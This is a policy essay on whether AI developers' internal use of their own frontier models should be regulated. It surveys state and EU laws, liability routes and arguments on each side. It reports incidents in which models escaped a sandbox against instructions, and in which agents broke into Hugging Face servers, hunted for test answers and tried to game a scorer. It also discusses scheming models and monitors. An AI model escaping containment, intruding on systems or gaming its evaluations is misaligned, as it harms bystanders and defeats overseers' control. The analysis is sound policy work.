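# Whether AI developers' internal use of their own models should be regulated

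## What internal AI use is and how law could reach it

Companies that build AI models usually start using them before anyone else can. An engineer might ask the newest model to write code, or an automated system might give it an experiment to run, while customers have only its predecessor. Internal use, which many writers call internal deployment, is the use of an AI model by its developer's own staff and systems, without access for outsiders. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that AI safety law has developed mostly around models that reach customers. Legislators, companies and researchers disagree about whether it should also cover models that have never left the company.

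The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Firms also use many small, specialised AI programs internally, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) excludes these because, with few exceptions, they are unlikely to do severe harm.

### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, is a well-documented case of internal use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, staff got an early version for internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, count at least six weeks of internal use before the announcement. Anthropic was worried enough about the model to hold a 24-hour review, its first such review,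 before opening it widely to staff, to check that it would not damage the company's own infrastructure. In later tests, Anthropic found that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against general release and gave access to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

The time between a model's first internal use and its release varies widely. OpenAI kept GPT-4 inside the company for roughly six months before releasing it. The published figure for GPT-5 is three weeks, but that is how long METR, an outside evaluator, had the model before launch. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI may have tested it internally for longer. Developers may never release some models.

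Internal use is a developer running its own model to get work done. It is distinct from training, testing and release. Training is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Testing is running the model to learn what it can do and how it behaves. Release is making the model available to anyone outside the developer, whether selected partners or the public, so Mythos Preview counts as released even though the public could not get it.

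In practice the activities overlap. Anthropic takes "snapshots" of a model at various points in training, and it has said that its staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of development, so that people were relying on the model while the company was still making it. Kwon and Casper describe how a model can drift from experiment to everyday tool without any one moment that clearly counts as putting it into service. (The American state laws speak of using a model "extensively" inside the company, and leave the word undefined.)

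Researchers also draw the outer boundary of internal use in different places. Stix and colleagues count only systems that the developer keeps exclusively to itself. Delaney and colleagues add internal versions of released models that have greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than the public versions. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) define the category by task, counting any model that the developer uses for work that shapes its own AI research or infrastructure, even if anyone can buy the same model. If a developer uses a product already on sale to generate training data for its next model, Stix and colleagues' definition excludes that use, Charnock and colleagues' includes it, and Delaney and colleagues' depends on how the developer has configured its own copy.

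### What the models do inside the company

Most public knowledge of internal AI use comes from the companies themselves. Charnock and colleagues list tasks including coding, AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models, safety research, and maintaining the systems that train and run models. OpenAI has said that its research team used Codex, its coding tool, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Sometimes staff ask a model for help directly. In other cases the model works as an agent, carrying out a long task by running programs and acting on the results, with nobody steering it for minutes or hours at a time. Such an agent may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs, and call on other AI systems. Anthropic says Mythos Preview has made its staff four times as productive on average.

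Models used internally may run with fewer safeguards than the versions customers get. Released models are normally trained to refuse harmful requests and come with content filters and usage limits. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which try to comply with any request. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview, without any safeguards, in a trial that measured how much the model helped people with virology protocols. Internal models can also have wider permissions. In a passage reproduced in a forum post titled *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic explains that it came to use the model "quite broadly", often with "greater affordances" (more things the model could do and reach) and less frequent human interaction than earlier models had. It is hard to tell how common this is across the industry. In 2025, Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies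 applied little scrutiny to their internal systems, but conceded that there was no public evidence either way.

### The laws and their wording

AI laws tend to attach duties to "deploying" a model or, in Europe, to "placing it on the market" or "putting it into service", so whether a law covers internal use often depends on what its verb means. Stix and colleagues read more than twenty enacted and proposed laws from the United States and the European Union and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

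California's frontier AI law, SB 53, excludes internal use from its definition of deployment. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in the policy archive AGORA, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when the main purpose is for the third party to develop or evaluate it. Anthropic engineers' use of Mythos Preview in March would therefore not count as deployment, and neither would giving government testers access to examine it. Separate clauses require developers to address internal use in their published safety frameworks and report on it to the state. The state's incident form must also include a question about whether internal use played a part.

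It is less settled whether EU law covers internal use. Kwon and Casper argue that the EU AI Act probably does, since "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use". The Act also has exemptions that free research, testing or development from duties that apply to products, but Kwon and Casper think that a company using a model to speed up its commercial AI development should not qualify for the scientific research exemption. Delaney and colleagues, however, think the Act does not specify whether internal use is in scope.

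A few terms recur in the American state laws. California defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a developer of such models whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" as possible sources of the risk, so harm that starts inside the company can qualify.

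Five instruments come up throughout the dispute:

- SB 53, in force since January 2026, obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and to send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES).
- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul approved in December 2025 on condition of amendments that, as the law firm Davis Polk explains, brought it closer to California's law, imposes much the same duties from January 2027.
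- Illinois SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, follows both laws and adds what the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, identifies as the first state requirement of independent safety audits.
- The EU AI Act obliges providers of the general-purpose models that it classes as carrying "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and a Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply.
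- US Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners.

### A ladder of possible rules

Rules on internal use can be arranged by how much they take out of the developer's hands.

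| Rule | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, though it may cooperate | Executive Order 14409 puts no duty on internal use |
| Confidential disclosure | Report to an authority that keeps the report from the public | Under SB 53, a summary of internal-use risk assessments goes to OES, normally every three months |
| Public disclosure | Publish how it handles the risk | Under SB 53, the framework on the developer's website must cover internal use |
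| Outside audit | Let an independent party check its compliance | Under Illinois SB 315, a yearly audit from 2028 |
| Approval | Wait for permission | A licence that a developer would need before putting a new frontier model to work on its own research |
| Prohibition | Refrain | A ban on letting a model modify its own weights |

The examples for approval and prohibition are hypothetical, since none of the five instruments requires permission for internal use or forbids it outright. Charnock and colleagues do include self-modification of weights among the uses that a developer might prohibit by its own policy. The closest recent event to a government ban came when the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a single frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service mentions in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

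One statute can combine several of these rules. California's SB 53 has a public part and a confidential part, and the state exempts the confidential summaries from its public records law. The engrossed Illinois bill, which the General Assembly published as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has both parts and also requires an audit. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must receive all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

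The order of the ladder is rough, especially near the bottom. A confidential report to an official can be much more detailed than a public one, so it may demand more of the developer. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give the public high-level summaries and keep sensitive details, such as where in the training process a model is used, for regulators and trusted third parties.

Moving from audit to approval is a larger step than moving from disclosure to audit. A disclosure rule requires a developer to report what it does but not to get permission, and an audit adds a check on the report. An approval rule, or licensing, forbids the activity until an authority permits it. Registration requires less than licensing, though the two can look alike. From January 2027, the Illinois bill bars a large frontier developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless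 it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. As the bill is worded, filing and paying are enough, and the agency does not have to judge whether the model is safe. Kwon and Casper describe a similar filing in New York.

### Three answers

People who would exempt internal use want legal duties to begin when a model reaches someone outside the company. Among governments, the Trump administration comes closest to this view. Its executive order makes even access before release voluntary, and says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing new models. The order takes no position on internal use as such. Parts of the AI industry have also fought state legislation. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports hard lobbying against the RAISE Act while it awaited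 the governor's decision. The lobbying was against the whole bill, so it does not show what the companies thought of the clauses on internal use.

The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have chosen to require disclosure, and Illinois has added an audit. Several researchers take the same approach. Delaney and colleagues offer a reporting standard meant to satisfy the California, New York and EU rules together, and Charnock and colleagues propose what the reports should contain. Singer and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, regard the California law as a possible blueprint for other governments.

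Institutions that support requiring approval for internal use are harder to identify. The usual comparison is with other hazardous industries. Stix and colleagues surveyed the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals, pesticides, experimental aircraft and nuclear research, and found risk evaluations, restrictions and limits on access even inside the organisation doing the work. However, they addressed their own recommendations to AI companies and did not call for a licence. In Congress, the closest proposal to an approval requirement is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers of advanced systems, and would forbid them to deploy a system without complying. Kwon and Casper show that the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody,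 so a company that used its model only internally would have to hand over materials on request but could keep using the model in the meantime.

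## The case for leaving internal use unregulated

Opposition to rules on internal use mostly follows from a broader view that law should govern what people do with AI and leave companies free to build it. The technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is one of the most persistent promoters of this view. Writing for the firm, Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments have long treated computers this way, holding people responsible for crimes they commit with computers while having no single law that dictates how manufacturers build them. A speaker quoted in *What Counts as an AI Startup*, from a16z's policy newsletter, would leave scientists and researchers alone until a product "hits the market".

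Perault does not mention internal use, so his case needs some extending to cover it. Extended that way, it rests on five premises:

1. Law should answer harm to others.
2. Harm to others normally begins when a developer releases a model or when somebody puts it to a particular use.
3. Existing law on negligence, computer intrusion and contracts already covers whatever escapes before then.
4. Developers bear much of the cost of their own internal accidents, so they have reason to prevent them.
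5. Rules written early fix bad methods in place.

### Regulating uses

Perault compares AI models to hammers. Someone who injures another person with a hammer has broken the law, and no separate law governs how factories make hammers. He adds that Congress imposed no duties on TCP/IP, the protocol that connects computer networks, and relied on the law to deal with people who misused it. On this view, a rule about how engineers train a model does not help fraud victims, since fraud is a crime whatever tool the fraudster used. Perault would rather see prosecutors trained to handle AI cases, and he supports new laws only against risks for which there is evidence.

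His examples suit the argument because punishing fraud, discrimination or the sharing of intimate images after the fact still does some good. Punishment would do much less good after an accident that killed thousands of people, which is why the safety rules for pathogens and nuclear research apply inside the laboratory. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, leaves some room for this worry in his case for what he calls "permissionless innovation". The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes this as letting experiments go ahead, with targeted law for specific abuses, unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. Thierer's principle does not settle the factual question of whether a frontier model inside a company is such a threat.

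The best objection to the idea that harm begins with release or use is that some of the most worrying risks arise while a developer is still training a model. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and sceptic of AI regulation who later advised the Trump White House, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan make this objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They have in mind models that deceive people or pursue aims their developers did not intend. Users have little ability to detect such properties, so a rule addressed to users comes too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer running a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets, where outsiders who had never used the model could lose money to it.

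Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a rule on uses could cover some of the risks of the trading model. Their concession shows that "regulating use" can mean two different kinds of law. The first prohibits harmful uses and could apply to a developer's internal use as it would to anyone else's. The second applies only once a product reaches the market, so it could not cover use inside the company before then. People who want internal use left alone need the second kind, but Perault's hammer analogy supports only the first, because a hammer's maker can also use it to hurt someone.

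### Whether existing law would reach an internal accident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested inside the company broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models rather than using them for work, but the victim of an attack by an internal coding agent would face much the same legal questions. Although his company was the victim, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, supported the claim that existing law suffices. He said the legal system for cyberattacks already works well and mainly needs enforcing and adapting, in an interview quoted in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face's CEO Says We Doesn't Need* (2026) on Townhall, a conservative site that opposes new AI regulation.

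A victim could not sue the model. The law imposes duties on persons, as LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, and an AI agent is not a person. The victim would have to sue the developer instead, and U.S. law offers several possible grounds for holding it liable.

| Legal route | Who could use it | What they would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), criminal | Federal prosecutors | Intentional access to a computer without authorisation; for one offence, also damage caused recklessly |
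| CFAA, civil | Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation | The violation, and normally at least $5,000 in losses |
| Negligence | The injured party | That the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm |
| Strict liability | The injured party | That the activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the harm; carelessness is irrelevant |
| Contract | Someone who has a contract with the developer | That the developer broke a term of it |

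The CFAA seems the most obvious law to apply, and lawyers at Ballard Spahr think a case is plausible. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest that a company acts recklessly if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, directs it to exploit software flaws and leaves it able to reach the internet. They cite two precedents. In 1991 a court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In 2021 another court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car's system.

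The difficulty is that the clause Cohen and colleagues rely on requires intentional access, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. Morris wrote his program to spread to other machines, and Porsche sent its update to the cars on purpose. A developer that built a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) to contain its model can say that it intended to keep the model out of other systems. This is probably the best answer to the security expert Bruce Schneier, who asks in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Act, and how the case differs from Morris's. The Act's civil section also rules out suits over the negligent design of software. When Cohen and colleagues wrote in August 2026, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

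A negligence claim would not require proof of intent. Mondaq's legal commentary *When AI Becomes the Hacker* suggests that negligence may better fit the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI deliberately disabled safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous outputs) and the harm fell on an uninvolved third party. The plaintiff would also need to show that the harm was foreseeable. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, gives some support for this by calling the risk of such an incident an "open secret" among developers.

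It is harder to say what reasonable care would have been. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a developer was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the norms for all of these are still forming. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) argues for strict liability, under which victims would not have to show negligence. Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, observes that lawyers have had the same trouble defining reasonable care for ordinary software for years, and that software companies disclaim liability in their contracts. Those contracts do not cover bystanders, who have not signed them.

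The victim also has to know that something happened and who did it. Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three had not noticed. According to reporting cited by Porcaro, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. The victim may also be able to prove only a small loss. According to an account in Schneier's post, the intruders reached only five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the test. The cost of investigating a break-in can count as loss under the CFAA, but American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial harm.

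So a third party harmed by an internal agent would have a reasonable negligence claim, a doubtful CFAA claim and no contract claim. Gaps in liability may be wider in other countries. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, asks whether UK law needs a new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system. The premise that the law does not exempt developers holds, but it is a weaker reason to require nothing in advance, because the victim's case would depend on information that only the developer has. A published safety framework would also give a court something to measure the developer's conduct against, so the liability argument is compatible with a disclosure rule.

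### What developers stand to lose

An agent that goes wrong during internal use will often damage its developer first, because it works on the developer's own code and machines, and the developer's next product may depend on both. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is the sort of precaution a self-interested company would take. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, also point to reputation. They think no laboratory wants headlines that trace a wave of cyberattacks to a model it had not submitted for testing. Calo adds that negligence law can push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security.

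However, a developer acting in its own interest weighs only its own losses. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by Mondaq, called a laboratory test that imposes costs on third parties "a classic externality", meaning a cost that falls on people outside the decision. Liability can shift part of that cost back to the developer, but a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth, and the company cannot pay more than that. Self-interest is therefore least reliable at preventing the largest accidents.

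Ramakrishnan objects in a law review article that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, even though society depends on them to discover those risks. Not all lawyers expect this effect. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risk assessment behind every decision to weaken a safeguard, because a documented analysis can help defeat an accusation of recklessness. Companies would still have little incentive to publish these assessments.

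### Rules written too early

In *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a January 2026 a16z podcast episode, Perault and two colleagues argue that rules on AI development are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to become obsolete. They would regulate harmful uses until researchers better understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the dangers it adds to existing ones. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ball expressed a related fear that early regulation could lock society into a poor arrangement.

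Good evidence supports the charge of obsolescence. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, used the same computing threshold as the state's current law. That month OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computation after the user asks a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but that the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

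The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* makes a libertarian version of the argument. It applies the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that no panel of officials can match the knowledge dispersed among millions of people, which they share through prices, reputations and other feedback. This is a reasonable point about products, but it fits internal use badly, because a model without customers has no market price or reviews, and only people inside one company know about it.

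Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept that officials understand the risks poorly, but conclude that the main task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand them better. Because the computing threshold failed, they would decide which developers to cover by their size rather than by their models' properties. A duty to report what happens inside the company also dictates less about methods than a technical standard does, so regulators have less to get wrong. Waiting has drawbacks too. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recall how epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu and missed its exponential growth until it was late to respond.

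### Three versions of the view

People who oppose rules on internal use disagree about what to do instead. Some want no new rules of any kind. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry* (2026) reported that founders and investors in San Francisco praised the White House's hands-off approach that October. Developers would still face some constraints without new statutes. In Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen described existing liability law, a few state laws and companies' regular briefings of national security officials as a kind of "off the books" regulation.

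Perault's position allows rules on uses, which can be more burdensome than they sound. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that attached duties to AI decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and insurance. They think a business might have had to write an impact assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such a law could burden thousands of ordinary firms without covering a frontier developer's internal coding agent.

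The third version is voluntary sharing with government testers. Ball and Frazier proposed in May 2026 that developers let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, examine models with new capabilities two or three weeks before general deployment. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, the federal cybersecurity agency could help likely victims prepare. They doubted that the president had authority to compel such testing, and hoped that a voluntary scheme would prevent a mandatory one. Loesel supported the proposal in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, partly out of fear that a compulsory review would become a political weapon. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), five leading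 developers had already agreed to such testing, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

Voluntary testing of this kind prepares the outside world for a release, so it does little about internal use. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before its announcement on 7 April. A three-week window before the announcement would have opened three weeks after internal use began, and the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 would have opened twelve days after. Neither window would open for a model that the developer never means to release. Ball has also come to doubt that such schemes stay voluntary. In an essay quoted by SmarterX, he described the executive order's programme as "de facto" licensing.

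### Who changed their view after July 2026

Few, if any, prominent advocates of the use-based argument seem to have publicly abandoned it after the July incidents. Among free-market bodies, the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, came closest. Just after the Hugging Face breach, it wrote that doing nothing "seems untenable" and that Congress was overdue to get involved. The Forum clearly rejected having no rules, though it may never have supported that position.

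After accepting voluntary tests, OpenAI went further in September and called for mandatory national safety requirements, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The article also reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, is working with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, on a bill about catastrophic risks. Thune had said in late July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while", so the incidents may have sped up the bill more than they changed anyone's mind. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi), describes it as a federal version of the California and New York laws, including the reports on internal use.

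Others did not change their positions. President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Mowshowitz saw no change in Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigns against AI regulation. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026), the legal scholar Kate Klonick takes the breach as a reason for caution about new rules and warns that self-serving hype about rogue AI is steering regulators toward the wrong fixes.

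## The case that an exemption leaves the riskiest systems uncovered

The main argument for covering internal use is that the danger is greatest before a model is released. Developers use their newest models inside the company before anyone else has them, often with fewer safeguards and wider access than customers' versions have, and outsiders cannot see how they are used. A law whose duties begin at release does not cover this period. It also gives developers a reason to keep their strongest models in-house, where those duties don't apply.

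The first three steps of the argument are factual claims, and the last two are judgements. When researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, set out much of this argument in 2025, they had little public evidence about safeguards or access. Three disclosures in 2026 provided more evidence.

### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed the first case on 20 July. An unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods, and had recently disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, was given an internal evaluation based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's rules called for posting to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model got out of its sandbox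 to follow them. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and later set records with it. The post seems to have harmed nobody. The model's persistence worried OpenAI because earlier models had given up at the same barrier.

The break-in at Hugging Face was more serious. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it came mainly from a research model that the company did not intend to release. Staff were testing how well the model could exploit software flaws and had reduced its safeguards for the test. Agents working on separate tasks began leaving messages for one another, and some searched for the test's answers on other companies' systems. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

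OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, writes that the agents had a general way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. They had misunderstood the program, and since OpenAI's version did not make the check they were trying to satisfy, the attack did not raise their scores. Some agents declined to join in, and one described the intrusion in its reasoning as "clearly unethical".

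The remaining disclosure was Anthropic's, about the three organisations whose systems its models had entered during tests.

### How well the steps hold

Few people dispute that developers use new models internally before releasing them. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates in *Under the Radar* that the best internal models of early 2026 were about two months ahead of any public model. It attributes the delay to ordinary engineering, since staff need weeks to train a model to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it at important tasks. Because some of that time goes to adding safeguards, employees who use the model in the meantime may be using it without them.

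Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, the company founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, have never released a model. Safe Superintelligence says its one product will be a safe superintelligence, so Stix and colleagues at Apollo infer that it will very likely not release any earlier model.

Some internal systems do run with fewer safeguards than public products. In 2025 Stix and colleagues could only infer this, reasoning that safeguards often make a model less capable and that a company has less reason to protect its staff from a model's faults than its customers, whose complaints damage its reputation. OpenAI has since confirmed that its July tests ran without the protections used on its public products and without the monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. It later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during such evaluations.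 On this one kind of task, OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the set-up that ChatGPT customers get.

In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) quotes research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning in Fortune as saying that often "internal safeguards have not been deployed". OpenAI's account suggests that safeguards can vary within a single company. Before the incident, it was already monitoring a large majority of the work done by the coding agents its engineers used every day, but it was not monitoring the cybersecurity tests.

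The 2026 cases show that outsiders may notice an effect without knowing its cause. Hugging Face detected an intrusion and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI told the public that its agents were responsible. Contestants on GitHub read and reused the unreleased model's work with no way of knowing that it had posted against instructions. California's OES now receives confidential summaries of internal-use risk assessments, and developers have sometimes let outside evaluators in, but a federal official has no general right to learn that a new model exists.

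Internal use is the period of greatest exposure for some harms but not for others. Fraudsters and amateur weapon-makers need access to a model, so the danger from them rises sharply at release, when the number of users goes from thousands to millions. A period of limited internal use can reduce that danger. OpenAI found several faults in its long-running model only because staff were using it, and fixed many of them before restoring access. Such trials are also valuable because, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so tests alone may miss dangerous capabilities.

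Other harms can also happen before release. A spy can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. The America First Policy Institute argues that theft is worse at this stage because the thief would have capabilities more advanced than any that the government and industry are using to defend themselves. An agent can also escape or sabotage its developer's research as soon as the developer starts using it. The argument doesn't need to show that the risk is greater before release than after. Some duty before release is justified if serious harm to outsiders can happen by then, and the Hugging Face case is strong evidence that it can.

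The last step of the argument, that an exemption would encourage secrecy, is a prediction. Stix and colleagues describe two commercial reasons to keep a strong model internal. It could do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, and rivals could not learn from a model they had never seen. An exemption would add a legal reason. The America First Policy Institute expects that companies could avoid a release-based scheme by altering a model slightly or saying they do not plan to release that version, but it gives no example of a company doing so. Developers also have a strong reason to release models, since customers pay for them. The exemption probably has little influence on the decision for now, but it would matter more if a company earned more from using a model than from selling it.

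### Different fears about the same gap

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. One is loss of control, particularly through "scheming" models, which covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. If a company unknowingly used such a model for its AI research, the model could gain resources and influence its successors while appearing to do its job. The other is concentrated power. A company that could go from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions might pull far ahead of its rivals, and perhaps of the state, before anyone outside noticed. They fear that this could disrupt democratic institutions. They acknowledge theft and misuse by employees but leave both outside the scope of their paper.

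The America First Policy Institute's argument starts with theft and misuse. It uses the term "undisclosed models" for fully trained models that only a company's staff know about and can use. It argues that Washington has been regulating the wrong models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic giving two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use, but it named only those two models. The institute points out that the same employees could still have used a more capable successor, a hypothetical "Mythos 5.5", and cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor later that month. The department had lifted or eased the controls by the end of June.

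Executive Order 14409 leaves a similar opening, since its 30-day access period depends on a planned release. The order also provides for officials and developers to work out together which "model(s) under development" the scheme covers, and the institute finds it unclear whether this would give the government access to them. It proposes three ways to close the gap:

- The agencies could interpret the existing voluntary scheme to include undisclosed models.
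- The president could require leading companies to give agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) access to them.
- Companies could report their best internal capabilities periodically, perhaps every month, under either a voluntary scheme or a compulsory one.

Under each option, the developer's role would begin when a model, at any stage of development, matched or beat the company's best result on the government's classified cyber tests.

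The institute is less convincing when it treats foreign researchers as a threat in themselves and says that "perhaps" half of all researchers at the top companies are unvetted Chinese nationals. A loose estimate of nationality is poor evidence of what any employee would do with a model, and a citizen with a security clearance could misuse one too. The concern about insiders does not depend on nationality. Employees can have access to versions without the usual refusals, and one person who used such a version to attack outside systems could do a great deal of harm.

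The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute concerned with democracy and civil rights, belongs to another part of American politics. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) calls for safeguards that cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. It appeared on 5 October, six days after the Brennan Center's *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

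This breadth of support makes some rule more likely, but the supporters may not want the same one. Early access for the NSA would help the government prepare for cyberattacks, but it would do little about a model that quietly corrupts research. Someone worried about concentrated power might also object to giving an intelligence agency exclusive use of the most capable systems. Stix and colleagues want developers to test for scheming before internal use and to limit which employees can use a model, which could reduce the risk without telling the government much.

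### Replies to the argument

One objection is that the 2026 incidents were tests that went wrong, and so reveal little about ordinary internal work. This is fair for the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases. In the Hugging Face test, OpenAI had lowered the safeguards to measure what its models could do, and had included many tasks that none of them had solved before, which encouraged the agents to try increasingly risky methods. A coding assistant fixing a bug under supervision works in very different conditions. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two self-described sceptics of AI doom, adds that there is little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition. The essay does not conclude that the risk is imaginary, however, because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

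Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a nonprofit that writes standards for controlling AI, answers the point about testing in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. He compares the break-in to a new aeroplane that crashes during a test flight onto people who were not even passengers. Transformer contrasts this with a carmaker whose staff crash souped-up trucks inside a closed arena, where they can hurt only themselves. Adler's comparison works because people under a flight path bear the risk of a test they have not agreed to, and it makes no difference to them that the aircraft is not yet in service. If anything, the comparison understates the problem with AI testing, because a plane crash is obvious, while two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not know it had happened.

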